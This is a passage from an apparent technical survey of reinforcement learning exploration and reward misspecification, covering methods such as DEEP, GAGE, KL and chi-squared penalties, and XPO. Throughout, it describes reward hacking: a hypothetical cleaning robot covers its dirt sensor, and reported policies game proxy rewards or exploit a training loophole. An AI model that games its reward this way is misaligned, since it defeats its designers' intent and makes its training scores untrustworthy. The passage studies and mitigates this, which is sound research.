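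Whitney and colleagues tested DEEP in a simulated hallway where a ball starts at one end. A goal near the start gives a reward of at most 0.1, and a goal at the far end gives 1.0. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that explores through an entropy bonus, found the near goal and stayed there. With DEEP added, SAC also found the near goal but went on to the far one.

They also compared the methods on four standard control tasks and on harder versions of each, with fewer starting positions and sparser rewards. On the original tasks, DEEP matched or slightly improved on SAC, while an ordinary novelty bonus made SAC much worse on two of the four. On the harder versions, DEEP learned fastest, while the ordinary bonus helped on two and hurt on the other two.

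DEEP needs a measure of how similar two situations are. Whitney and colleagues used a distance between lists of joint and object positions and speeds, which is much easier to define than a useful distance between camera images. Under the product rule, the task policy also still has considerable influence over exploration. If that policy gives the unfamiliar action a probability of one in a million, the learner in the example above tries it only about twice in 100,000 choices. DEEP therefore works best with training methods that keep the task policy fairly random.

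Seeking out new areas can also be the wrong approach. In another version of the hallway, Whitney and colleagues put a very small goal close to the start. SAC found it sooner than DEEP because SAC's random jitter searched the area around the start more thoroughly.

### Restarting exploration after a stall

*Reannealing of Decaying Exploration Based On Heuristic Measure in Deep Q-Network* (Wang and Vinel, 2020) keeps ordinary ε-greedy exploration but restarts the schedule when the learner gets stuck. Its example is *Lunar Lander*, a simulated landing task with a bonus of 100 for coming to rest and a penalty of 100 for crashing. The learner learned to avoid crashing by hovering until the episode ran out of time. By then ε had fallen to 0.01, too low for it to escape this policy.

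Wang and Vinel added a counter that rises by one whenever an episode runs out of time and halves whenever one ends early. When the counter reaches 10, ε returns to 1 and starts falling again. With this rule, the average score reached about 200, which corresponds to a smooth landing in the right place. Without it, the learner never reached that level in 10,000 episodes. The results cover two decay rates on one task and show individual training runs without averaging across runs, so they illustrate the idea but provide little evidence of how reliably it works.

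The rule works because the designers know that hovering is bad. As Wang and Vinel explain, a learner that has stopped improving may be in a poor local optimum or close to the best solution, and the training loss alone isn't enough to tell which. Their counter adds a small part of the intended reward that the training reward leaves out. A rule that restarted exploration whenever the score went flat would do so when the cleaning robot was cleaning properly at C as well as when it was idling at A, and would keep doing so until the robot found the dirt sensor.

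### Local optima in dense rewards

Dense rewards, which give credit for every small sign of progress, can also create local optima where learning gets stuck. In *Goal Achievement Guided Exploitation*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot dog to walk along a balance beam. Under PPO, the dog learned to steady itself on the beam and then stopped exploring, although it was also rewarded for moving forward. On a tightrope task, three of five humanoids trained with one PPO setting stood still to save energy and avoid falling.

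Their method, GAGE, ties the randomness of the actions to progress. If g is the learner's current return as a fraction of the best attainable, the standard deviation of its actions may not fall below

σ₀(1 − g)

With σ₀ = 0.5, this minimum starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.4 when the learner has achieved a fifth of the goal and to 0.1 at four-fifths. A robot that earns little reward by standing still therefore has to keep moving at random, even after its policy has settled.

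With this setting, GAGE solved all five difficult tasks that Yan and colleagues designed, while PPO with default settings failed. Tuning PPO's entropy bonus for each task helped considerably on four but made no noticeable difference on the fifth, the balance beam. The gains were smaller on twelve humanoid tasks from an existing benchmark, where GAGE matched the best alternatives on most and beat them on three.

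Yan and colleagues found that the best constant entropy bonus did better than the best schedule for lowering it, possibly because changing the bonus also changes the training objective. A novelty bonus kept the actions random for longer, but the policies still did not solve the tasks. The researchers suspect that most of the new states a humanoid reaches involve falling over in different ways.

GAGE needs a rough estimate of the best possible return. When Yan and colleagues set the target at a tenth or a quarter of what tuned PPO achieved, GAGE failed to learn anything useful on four of the five tasks because it reduced the noise too early. With a target ten times too high, the noise stayed too strong for the policy to settle. The method also helps little when rewards are sparse and far away, since it still depends on random actions to find them.

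When the part of the reward that describes the goal is available separately, GAGE measures progress by that part alone, because the extra terms that guide learning may not match what the designers want. This makes the exploration schedule less sensitive to misleading terms, but training still maximises the total reward.

### No method is best everywhere

The two hallways show that which method performs better can depend on the landscape. Wolpert and Macready proved a general version of this in 1997, known as the no-free-lunch theorem. All search methods that never test the same solution twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible assignment of scores to a finite set of solutions.

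A row of five behaviours, each with a different score, illustrates what the theorem does and does not imply. There are 120 ways to rank them from worst to best. Averaged over all 120, any order of testing takes three tests to find the best behaviour. But if the designers know that the scores rise to a single peak and then fall, as the intended reward does for the cleaning robot, only 16 rankings are possible, and the peak is usually near the middle. Testing outwards from the middle then takes 2.2 tests on average, while starting at the two ends takes 3.8. Starting in the middle takes slightly more than three tests on average over the other 104 rankings, but that doesn't matter if those rankings never occur.

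Real tasks do not resemble a uniform sample of all possible landscapes. Objects move continuously, small changes to a policy usually have small effects, and reaching a new state often opens up further options. A method that exploits these regularities can be reliably better across a wide range of real tasks without contradicting the theorem. But the theorem does rule out guaranteeing that a method is better without assuming anything about the landscape.

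Experiments can rank exploration methods only for the kinds of landscape they include. Whitney and colleagues note that the designers of the standard control tasks they used had adjusted each one until at least one existing algorithm could solve it. Many of the tasks also started the learner in a wide range of positions, so it met valuable states without searching for them. Simple action noise looked sufficient on these tasks, and its weakness became clear only when they narrowed the starting positions and removed the intermediate rewards.

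## When the training reward is wrong

A schedule that is certain to find the highest training reward will fail if no policy with that reward is acceptable, and better exploration can only make it fail sooner. Several research groups have therefore tried deliberately limiting the search. Their methods can prevent the worst outcomes, but the designers must know roughly how wrong the reward is, or already have a policy or data they trust.

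### Certain success can be certain failure

The proof takes a few lines. Let M be the set of policies with the highest training reward, and suppose that none of them is acceptable. At any step t, the current policy cannot be both acceptable and in M, so

P(acceptable at t) ≤ 1 − P(in M at t)

If the schedule makes the probability that the learned policy is in M tend to 1, the probability that the policy is acceptable tends to 0. For the cleaning robot, M contains only E, the policy of covering the dirt sensor, so slow enough annealing leads to E.

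Stopping slightly short of the maximum training reward doesn't help. Suppose every acceptable policy falls short of the maximum by at least g. If the learner's expected shortfall is δ, then by Markov's inequality its policy is acceptable with probability at most δ/g. A tighter convergence bound therefore lowers the upper limit on this probability. If only proper cleaning is acceptable, g is 3, so an expected shortfall of 0.3 leaves at most a 10% chance of proper cleaning, and one of 0.03 leaves at most 1%.

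The outcome differs if the bad policy is only a local optimum. Suppose a partial repair to the sensor cuts the training reward for E from 10 to 5. Proper cleaning, C, now scores highest, at 7. A robot that starts at E and accepts only improvements will keep covering the sensor, because the next behaviour, D, scores 3. Annealing with c of at least 2 lets it leave E and eventually reach C. Wider search therefore helps after the repair but does harm before it. The designers cannot tell from the training score which case they are in, because in both the robot moves to a higher-scoring behaviour.

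### Hackable rewards

A wrong reward can also mislead training on the way to a perfectly good maximum. Skalse and colleagues wanted to know when this is impossible, whatever route training takes. They call two rewards *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, a switch from π to π′ improves one return and worsens the other. If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable.

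Their example is a robot with three rooms to clean. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but the training reward is 1 for each room. If the robot follows a fixed plan, these rewards are unhackable. If the kitchen is really worth 3, they are hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more training reward than cleaning only the kitchen (2 rather than 1) but is really worth less (2.5 rather than 3).

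Even the original pair of rewards is hackable if the robot can make random choices. A robot that cleans only the kitchen earns a training reward of 1 and an intended reward of 2. If it instead always cleans the attic, and also cleans the bedroom on a random fifth of days, its training reward rises to 1.2 while its intended reward falls to 1.3.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, in any finite decision problem, two rewards are unhackable over the set of all policies, including random ones, only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Unhackable means that no change of policy raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Except in those two cases, some small change in these frequencies raises one sum and lowers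 the other. Such a change is always possible from a policy that gives every action some probability.

The theorem still holds if we consider only policies close to the best training reward, or only policies that nearly always take one action but keep a little exploration. For example, a robot that cleans all three rooms but skips the attic 5% of the time loses 0.05 in both rewards. If it instead skipped the kitchen 4% of the time, it would lose 0.04 in training reward and 0.08 in intended reward, so the worse policy would get the higher training reward. The problem remains at every finite step as the exploration rate ε is lowered towards zero.

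Finite sets of policies, such as the deterministic policies of a finite problem, are an exception. If at least two policies in the set behave differently, every intended reward has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. There may be little choice of partner, though. In a problem with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found that rewards can produce 12 of the 24 possible rankings of the four deterministic policies. In each of the 12, only one pair of policies can be tied without making all four equal.

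Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. The two skipping robots differ by only 0.03 in intended reward, and cleaning every room is still the best policy under both rewards. The definition also counts policies with low training reward and high intended reward, which training is unlikely to find. For example, they note that a dishwashing agent will probably not solve climate change along the way. The theorem shows that no wrong reward is safe along every possible path, but it doesn't show that training will follow a harmful path.

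### Low average error is not enough

Designers often fit a reward model to judgements about a sample of behaviour, check that its average error is small, and then train a policy to maximise the model's score. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) showed that a small average error does not limit how bad that policy can be. They measure how bad a policy is by its regret, which is 0 for the best policy under the intended reward and 1 for the worst.

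Suppose the cleaning robot covered its sensor on one day in a thousand in the data. A reward model gives the correct intended reward for A to D but gives E 11 instead of 0. As a fraction of the range of intended rewards, which is 10, the average error is

0.001 × 11/10 = 0.0011

A policy that maximises this model's score covers the sensor every day and has a regret of 1. If E never appears in the data, the average error is zero.

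In general, the data is unsafe at error level ε if some bad policy's actions have a total probability below ε in the data. A reward model can then overrate all of those actions and still pass the test. An exploration schedule that tries everything will eventually find the overrated behaviour, whereas a learner that keeps to familiar behaviour might never find it.

Fluri and colleagues also proved when safety returns. If the data gives every action in every state a positive probability, regret stays below L whenever the average error is less than

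(1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × D_min × L

where D_min is the lowest of those probabilities. When there is only one state, as in the robot example, this simplifies to 0.71 × D_min × L. With D_min = 0.001, keeping regret below 0.5 takes an average error below 0.00035. In a problem with a million combinations of state and action, D_min is at most one in a million, so keeping regret below 0.1 takes an average error below about 7 × 10⁻⁸. No general bound can be looser than this one by more than a factor of √2.

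Spreading the data more evenly does not always solve the problem. Suppose there are at least 1/ε bad policies and no two of them ever do the same thing in the same state. The probabilities that the data assigns to their behavior cannot add up to more than 1, so at least one policy gets ε or less, and no choice of data is safe. For an error of 1%, a hundred such policies are enough. Fluri and colleagues argue that chatbots come close to this because a harmful answer can take so many forms, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space.

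A penalty for moving away from a reference policy only partly solves the problem. If the data covers everything and the reward model is accurate enough, the trained policy will have less regret than the reference policy, provided that moving away from the reference policy is worth the penalty under the intended reward. But for any fixed penalty and error level, the data is still unsafe if it gives too little probability to what the worst policy does. For language models trained on human preferences, the data is unsafe if every prompt has some bad answer that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give.

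For training without a penalty, Fluri and colleagues found an exact test, a set of linear inequalities that the data distribution must satisfy. Writing them down requires knowing the intended reward, so the test is practical only in toy problems. All these results concern the worst case. They show that a misleading reward model can pass the accuracy test, but not how often ordinary training would produce one. Fluri and colleagues describe them as weak evidence about real systems.

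### What happens as optimisation gets stronger

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable learners do more damage when the reward is wrong. They wrote nine wrong rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. They mainly varied the size of the neural network, but also tested changes in the number of training steps, the precision of the actions and the quality of the observations.

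Larger networks lowered the intended reward in five of the nine cases, and in four of these the drop was sudden. In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Policies from smaller networks let a car merge onto a highway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Above a certain network size, the policy stopped the car on the on-ramp. This let the many cars on the highway go faster, which raised the average speed. The average journey time also rose, because the merging car never finished its journey.

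An ordinary check of the reward would probably have missed the problem, because the training and intended rewards were positively correlated in most of the tasks, and the correlation was usually still high after training. But a wrong reward did not always cause trouble. In *Riverraid*, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so they also got higher game scores.

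Pan and colleagues varied four things, none of which is an exploration schedule. They treat all four as ways to enlarge the range of policies that the learner can effectively search. Exploration also enlarges this range, but the evidence about schedules in particular is indirect.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same effect in language models. Human judgement is too expensive to consult at every stage of training, so a large "gold" reward model took its place. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. It rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gain followed the formula

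R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's choices have moved from those of the starting policy. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it learned from.

The gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is about 2.7 times as far. So, whatever the constants, a policy that reaches 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak has lost everything it gained.

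Larger policies scored better overall and gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence as those of smaller policies. At a given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score, so in these experiments it worked no better than stopping training earlier.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The same formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the policies' tendency to write longer answers did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

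According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the last. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), updates realigned a reward model that predicted only a numerical score, but the policy overoptimised it again within 200 training steps of each update.

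Much of this evidence still uses a model's judgments in place of people's. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a 70-billion-parameter gold model to evaluate policies optimised against reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Such experiments measure how far the small models' scores diverge from the large model's, and the large model may also be flawed.

### Stopping early

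An invented example with the cleaning robot shows the rise and fall. Suppose the robot's starting policy chooses behaviours A to E with probabilities of 30%, 30%, 30%, 9% and 1%. Training maximises the expected training reward minus τ times the KL divergence from this policy. The result is the same Boltzmann policy at temperature τ as with an entropy bonus, except that each behaviour is also weighted by its starting probability. Lowering τ is again a form of cooling.

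| τ | Days with the sensor covered | Training reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 1% | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 3% | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| 1.5 | 17% | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 39% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 93% | 9.8 | 0.7 |

As τ starts to fall, the robot mostly replaces idling with cleaning, which improves both rewards. As τ falls further, it replaces cleaning with covering the sensor. The best temperature is about 1.6, but it can't be identified from the training reward.

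In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in small decision problems, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They increased the optimisation pressure by lowering either the weight of an entropy bonus or the temperature of a Boltzmann policy. In 19.3% of their experiments, the intended reward was lower at full pressure than at some earlier point. That percentage depends on how they generated the pairs of intended and training rewards, so it isn't an estimate of the risk in real tasks.

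Their explanation is geometric. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Each reward defines a direction in this space, and training moves the policy roughly in the direction of the training reward. If that direction is less than 90° from the intended reward's direction, both rewards rise at first. When the policy reaches a face, it can't go any further in that direction and slides along the face instead. The new direction still raises the training reward but may lower the intended one.

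In this picture, designers who know that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ can avoid lowering the intended reward by stopping when the training reward is rising at less than sin θ times its fastest possible rate. That threshold is half the fastest rate for θ = 30° and 87% of it for θ = 60°. The training reward rises at cos φ times its fastest possible rate, where φ is the angle between the direction of travel and the training reward. When cos φ is less than sin θ, φ + θ is more than 90°, so the intended reward could be more than 90° from the direction of travel, in which case it falls.

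The rule prevented the drop in every experiment, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as any reward within the angle θ might fall, even if the intended reward would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

The method can start from random choices, so it does not need a trusted reference policy, but it does need an upper bound on θ. If the designers set θ too low, the result can be as bad as if they had not stopped. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the intended reward. The method also requires estimates of how often the policy takes each action in each state, which can be noisy and take a lot of computation in large problems.

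### Staying close to a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers usually choose a training reward because it works for the behaviour they have in mind. They represent that behaviour as a reference policy, such as human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning, and assume that the training and intended rewards have a positive correlation r on what this policy does. The two rewards may differ by any amount on other behaviour.

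They then proved a lower bound on the gain in intended reward over the reference policy:

intended gain ≥ (1/r) × [ training gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

Each gain is in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the reference policy. A policy's *occupancy* is the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's occupancy is from the reference policy's. If p and q are the new and reference policies' shares for each combination, χ² is the sum of p²/q over all combinations, minus 1. The designers can maximise the expression in brackets, although they cannot maximise the intended reward directly.

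If the robot's starting policy is the reference, r is 0.80. Covering the sensor every day brings a training gain of 2.8 but a penalty of 5.9, because the reference policy almost never does it. Cleaning properly every day brings a gain of 1.3 and a penalty of 0.9. The policy with the best total cleans properly on 93% of days and covers the sensor on the other 7%. It earns an intended reward of 9.3, compared with 4.2 for the reference policy and at most 7.2 with a KL penalty. The chi-squared penalty does better because it grows in proportion to p/q, while the KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of p/q.

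The result depends heavily on the reference policy. If it chose all five behaviours equally often, r would be only 0.07. The best penalised policy would then cover the sensor on half of all days and earn 3.4, barely more than the reference policy's 3.2. At the other extreme, if the reference policy never chooses a behaviour, the bound rules that behaviour out. This excludes unknown hacks, but also any good behaviour that only exploration would have found.

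Laidlaw and colleagues tested occupancy penalties on five tasks. The table shows the intended reward. Where they tried two versions of the chi-squared penalty, it shows the better result.

| Task | Reference policy | Training reward alone | With penalty | Trained on intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
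| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

The penalty prevented disaster on every task, but for pandemic restrictions it closed only about a sixth of the gap between the reference policy and training on the intended reward. The results also somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that gave the highest intended reward, and a designer who cannot measure the intended reward could not choose the strength that way.

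Language-model training usually penalises changes in the probabilities of individual actions, which can be much weaker than penalising changes in occupancy. In the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy is very similar to it at every step, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a bound like theirs in general. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent when a chatbot gives a single response, but not when a system takes many steps.

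*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains against the worst intended reward that has the assumed correlation with the training reward. The resulting penalty is similar to Laidlaw and colleagues', but the bound is tighter. For the robot that cleans on 93% of days, the new bound guarantees an improvement of 3.0 points, compared with 2.4 under Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. The actual improvement is 5.1 points.

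They also found that policies trained with the earlier method still did things the reference policy never did. The method estimates the penalty with a second neural network, which had not been trained enough to recognise unfamiliar behaviour. Training the network more reduced the problem considerably. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, the network detected no unfamiliar behaviour, but Liu and colleagues suspect it may have missed some.

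The designers still have to choose r. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case score. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. This doesn't require the intended reward, but the guarantee doesn't apply if the real correlation is lower than the chosen r.

### Restricting the direction of training

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, limit how training can change the network's weights instead of how the policy can behave. In their experiments, the main direction of change stayed fairly constant during normal training but shifted much more when a model learned to exploit a loophole. Their method works as follows:

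1. Train the model briefly on examples that contain no loophole.
2. Find the few directions that account for most of the resulting change in the weights.
3. During reinforcement learning, keep only the part of each update that lies along those directions.

They tested it on a 3-billion-parameter model learning mathematics, with a loophole in the prompts that let the model earn reward without solving the problems. Under ordinary training, the model was exploiting the loophole within about 50 steps, and after two passes through the data its score on problems without the loophole was zero. Two methods that smooth the training landscape also ended with a score of zero. With the restriction, the score was between 0.51 and 0.53, depending on the number of directions.

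Allowing only one direction gave the strongest protection, and the model did not exploit the loophole within 400 steps. With five or ten directions, it learned more but began exploiting the loophole after about 200 steps, so the restriction can delay hacking without preventing it. The method needs no reference policy, but it requires clean examples and depends on the directions learned from them not also leading to the loophole. Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary, and they tested only one model and one kind of loophole.

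## Exploration that collects feedback on the reward

A learner that explores widely under a fixed, wrong reward eventually finds the behaviour that the reward overrates. If people judge each new behaviour and the designers refit the reward to those judgements, finding that behaviour exposes the error. This is the strongest argument that exploration can reduce misspecification, but it depends on the judges being able to see the aspects of the behaviour that matter.

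### Refitting the reward during training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses from a language model, and the designers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The offline version does this once, before training. The online version repeats a loop:

1. Draw a prompt and sample two responses to it.
2. Ask a judge, who may be a person or another model, which response is better.
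3. Add the answer to the data and refit the reward model.
4. Retrain the policy on the new reward model, with a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy, and return to step 1.

Most analyses assume that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r*(y) − r*(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Here r* is the true reward. A response that scores 1 point higher on r* wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher wins 95%.

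A formula in the work of Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, shows why the loop should help. Let r̂ be the learned reward, π̂ the policy trained on it and π* the best policy, all under the same penalty. Then

shortfall of π̂ ≤ average of (r* − r̂) under π* + average of (r̂ − r*) under π̂

The first term is how much the reward model underestimates the reward for what the best policy does, and the second is how much it overestimates the reward for what the trained policy does, so errors about other behavior are harmless.

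Comparisons of the policy's own responses provide evidence about the second term. If the reward model gives 11 points to covering the dirt sensor, as in the earlier example, the robot covers it, the judges compare the result with a day of cleaning, and the score for covering the sensor falls. This correction doesn't happen if the reward model is fitted only before training.

The first term is harder to reduce. If the reward model scores a good response too low, the policy rarely produces it, so people rarely compare it with other responses.

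### Exploratory Preference Optimization

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, address this problem with an algorithm called XPO. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The best penalised policy for a reward r is again the Boltzmann policy weighted by the reference policy π_ref, so each response's probability is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. The policy therefore implies a reward:

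r(y) = τ log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + a constant

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the observed judgements are as likely as possible.

Running DPO online does not guarantee enough exploration to find a near-optimal policy quickly. Xie and colleagues construct a problem with two responses in which the reference policy rarely gives the better one. With at least some fixed probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first ½ exp(1/(8τ)) rounds scores at least 1/8 below the best penalised score, where τ is the weight of the penalty. That is about 260 rounds at τ = 0.02 and 134,000 at τ = 0.01. OpenAI's InstructGPT reportedly worked best with τ between these two values.

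XPO instead takes one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy in each round. It then chooses the policy that minimises

α Σ log π(ỹ) − Σ log σ( h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) ), where h(y) = τ log( π(y)/π_ref(y) )

The second sum is the usual DPO fit to winning responses y⁺ and losing responses y⁻. The first sum is the exploration term, which lowers the probability of responses ỹ drawn from the reference policy and so leaves more for other responses, as far as the judgements allow. As in R-max, the learner optimistically assumes that the best policy beats the reference by more than the data alone suggest, until comparisons show otherwise.

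After T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy found so far falls short of the best penalised score by at most a constant times

(V + R) e^(2R) √( C log(|Π|T/δ) log²T / T )

R is the largest possible reward and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can represent. The theorem assumes the following:

- The judges' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model for some true reward.
- The policy class contains the best penalised policy.
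- No policy in the class makes any response more than exp(V/τ) times as likely, or as unlikely, as the reference policy does.
- The *coverability* C is small. This means that some single distribution gives every response at least 1/C of the probability that any policy in the class gives it.
- Nothing is random except the starting prompt and the policy's own choices, which is true of writing text.
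- The learner finds the exact minimum in each round, although the objective is not convex.

Coverability is a much weaker requirement than good coverage by the reference policy. For the robot's five behaviours, C is at most 5, because a uniform distribution gives each behaviour a probability of one fifth. By contrast, a reference policy that covers the sensor on 1% of days would need a factor of 100. The weak point is the e^(2R) term, which multiplies the number of rounds by about e⁴, or 55, for each extra point of reward range.

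### Choosing which responses to compare

The exponential factor arises because a comparison with a very poor response carries little information. Suppose two responses are 5 and 6 points better than the reference response. They beat it 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, so separating them by two standard errors takes about 2,000 comparisons of each with the reference, but only about 15 comparisons with each other.

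Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, therefore stop drawing second responses from the reference policy. Their method, SE-POPO, runs in stages, and each stage draws them from the policy that the previous stage produced. The number of comparisons then grows like R⁷ if preference probabilities are a weighted sum of known features.

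Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that exploration can fail when an algorithm compares the wrong responses. An earlier algorithm, VPO, draws both responses from the current policy. In an example with one good response and two bad ones, VPO keeps choosing the bad ones because of high uncertainty about how they compare with the good one, but it compares them only with each other. With probability at least 16%, it remains at least half a point below the optimum for ½ exp(R/τ) rounds. Drawing one response from a poor reference policy can also fail for exponentially many rounds. Li and Yan's method instead compares responses from the current and previous policies, and its total loss grows like T^((τ+1)/(τ+2)), which is close to √T when τ is small. The proof assumes a finite set of responses and no prompts.

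The exploration term can also fail. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) analyses a bonus that favours reward models under which some policy could score highly. Adding the same number to every reward increases this bonus without changing any preference or the resulting policy, so the bonus has no effect. Measuring rewards relative to a baseline policy prevents this, and XPO's term does so implicitly. The paper proposes a different correction, which favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

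So far the practical gains from deliberate exploration are small. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, with a reward model as the judge. On new prompts of the same kind with the same judge, the win rate was 72.4% for online DPO, 73.0% for XPO and 73.3% for SE-POPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a public benchmark with a different model as judge, the length-corrected scores were 36.1%, 38.2% and 40.1%, respectively.

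### Avoiding uncertainty or seeking it

When no further feedback is available, Xiong and colleagues recommend pessimism. They subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each learned reward, and the penalty is large for responses unlike those in the data. This prevents overestimates of the trained policy's reward, which were the second term in the shortfall. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, one version of the method produces a policy that, with high probability, is at least as good as a chosen reference policy, however poor the data. Like the chi-squared penalty, pessimism discourages untried behaviour whether it is good or bad.

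The online version uses two policies. The main one maximises the current estimate of the reward. The other chooses responses whose value compared with the main policy's responses is most uncertain, but it may move away from the main policy only as far as the expected information justifies. The method needs no initial data. With d features, it comes within ε of the best penalised score after a number of comparisons proportional to d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The constant of proportionality again grows exponentially with the size of the rewards.

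Nobody knows how to calculate this uncertainty exactly for a neural network, so the experiments use simpler substitutes. In one, Xiong and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 25,000 initial comparisons and then 52,000 new ones over three rounds. The second response in each new comparison came from the initial policy. A 13-billion-parameter reward model both labeled the comparisons and scored the final results. The online method scored 2.67, against 2.15 for offline DPO with the same total number of comparisons. On unfamiliar prompts, the scores were 2.46 and 1.71.

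However, another method reached 2.59 and 2.41 without any new judgements. It fitted a reward model once and used it to label new responses from the policy. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from training on better responses, and little from correcting the reward.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Even an accurate reward model can be a poor guide for training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish a reward model's accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly, from its *reward variance*, the variance of its scores across the current policy's responses. A model that scores three likely responses 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 may rank them perfectly, but the scores are so close to their average that the policy gradient is almost zero.

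Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The result holds for both the true reward and the learned one, and it assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

One test of the idea used a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with a separate reward model standing in for the true reward. Training on a reward with perfect rankings but compressed scores (variance 0.11) raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate rewards with higher variance. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one learned reward worked better than training on the true reward directly. Overoptimisation can erode this advantage with longer training.

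These results give another reason to collect comparisons during training. A reward model trained only on the policy's own responses had a variance of 0.63 and ranked 66% of such responses correctly, compared with 0.31 and 59% for one trained only on responses from other sources. Any reward model also has low variance when the policy gives almost the same response every time, and more varied sampling can restore the variance.

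High variance speeds up training towards whatever the reward model scores highly. In a second experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise as much.

### What the judges can see

Suppose one group of judges sees only the robot's sensor reading at the end of the day, and another group sees the room. Each group follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The first group judges by the training reward, so it prefers a covered sensor (10) to proper cleaning (7) 95% of the time. The second group judges by the intended reward, which gives the covered sensor 0 and proper cleaning 10, so it almost always prefers cleaning.

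In this example, the reference policy is the earlier starting policy, which covers the sensor on 1% of days, and the penalty has strength 1. Each group has already compared the other four behaviours often enough for the reward model to score them correctly by that group's standard. Nobody has judged a day with the sensor covered, so the reward model's score for such a day is extrapolated and may be 12 or 5.

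| Judges see | Guess for covering the sensor | Days covered before feedback | Days covered after feedback | Intended reward before | Intended reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The room | 12 | 20% | almost 0% | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| The room | 5 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| The sensor reading | 12 | 82% | 39% | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| The sensor reading | 5 | 0.4% | 39% | 9.5 | 5.8 |

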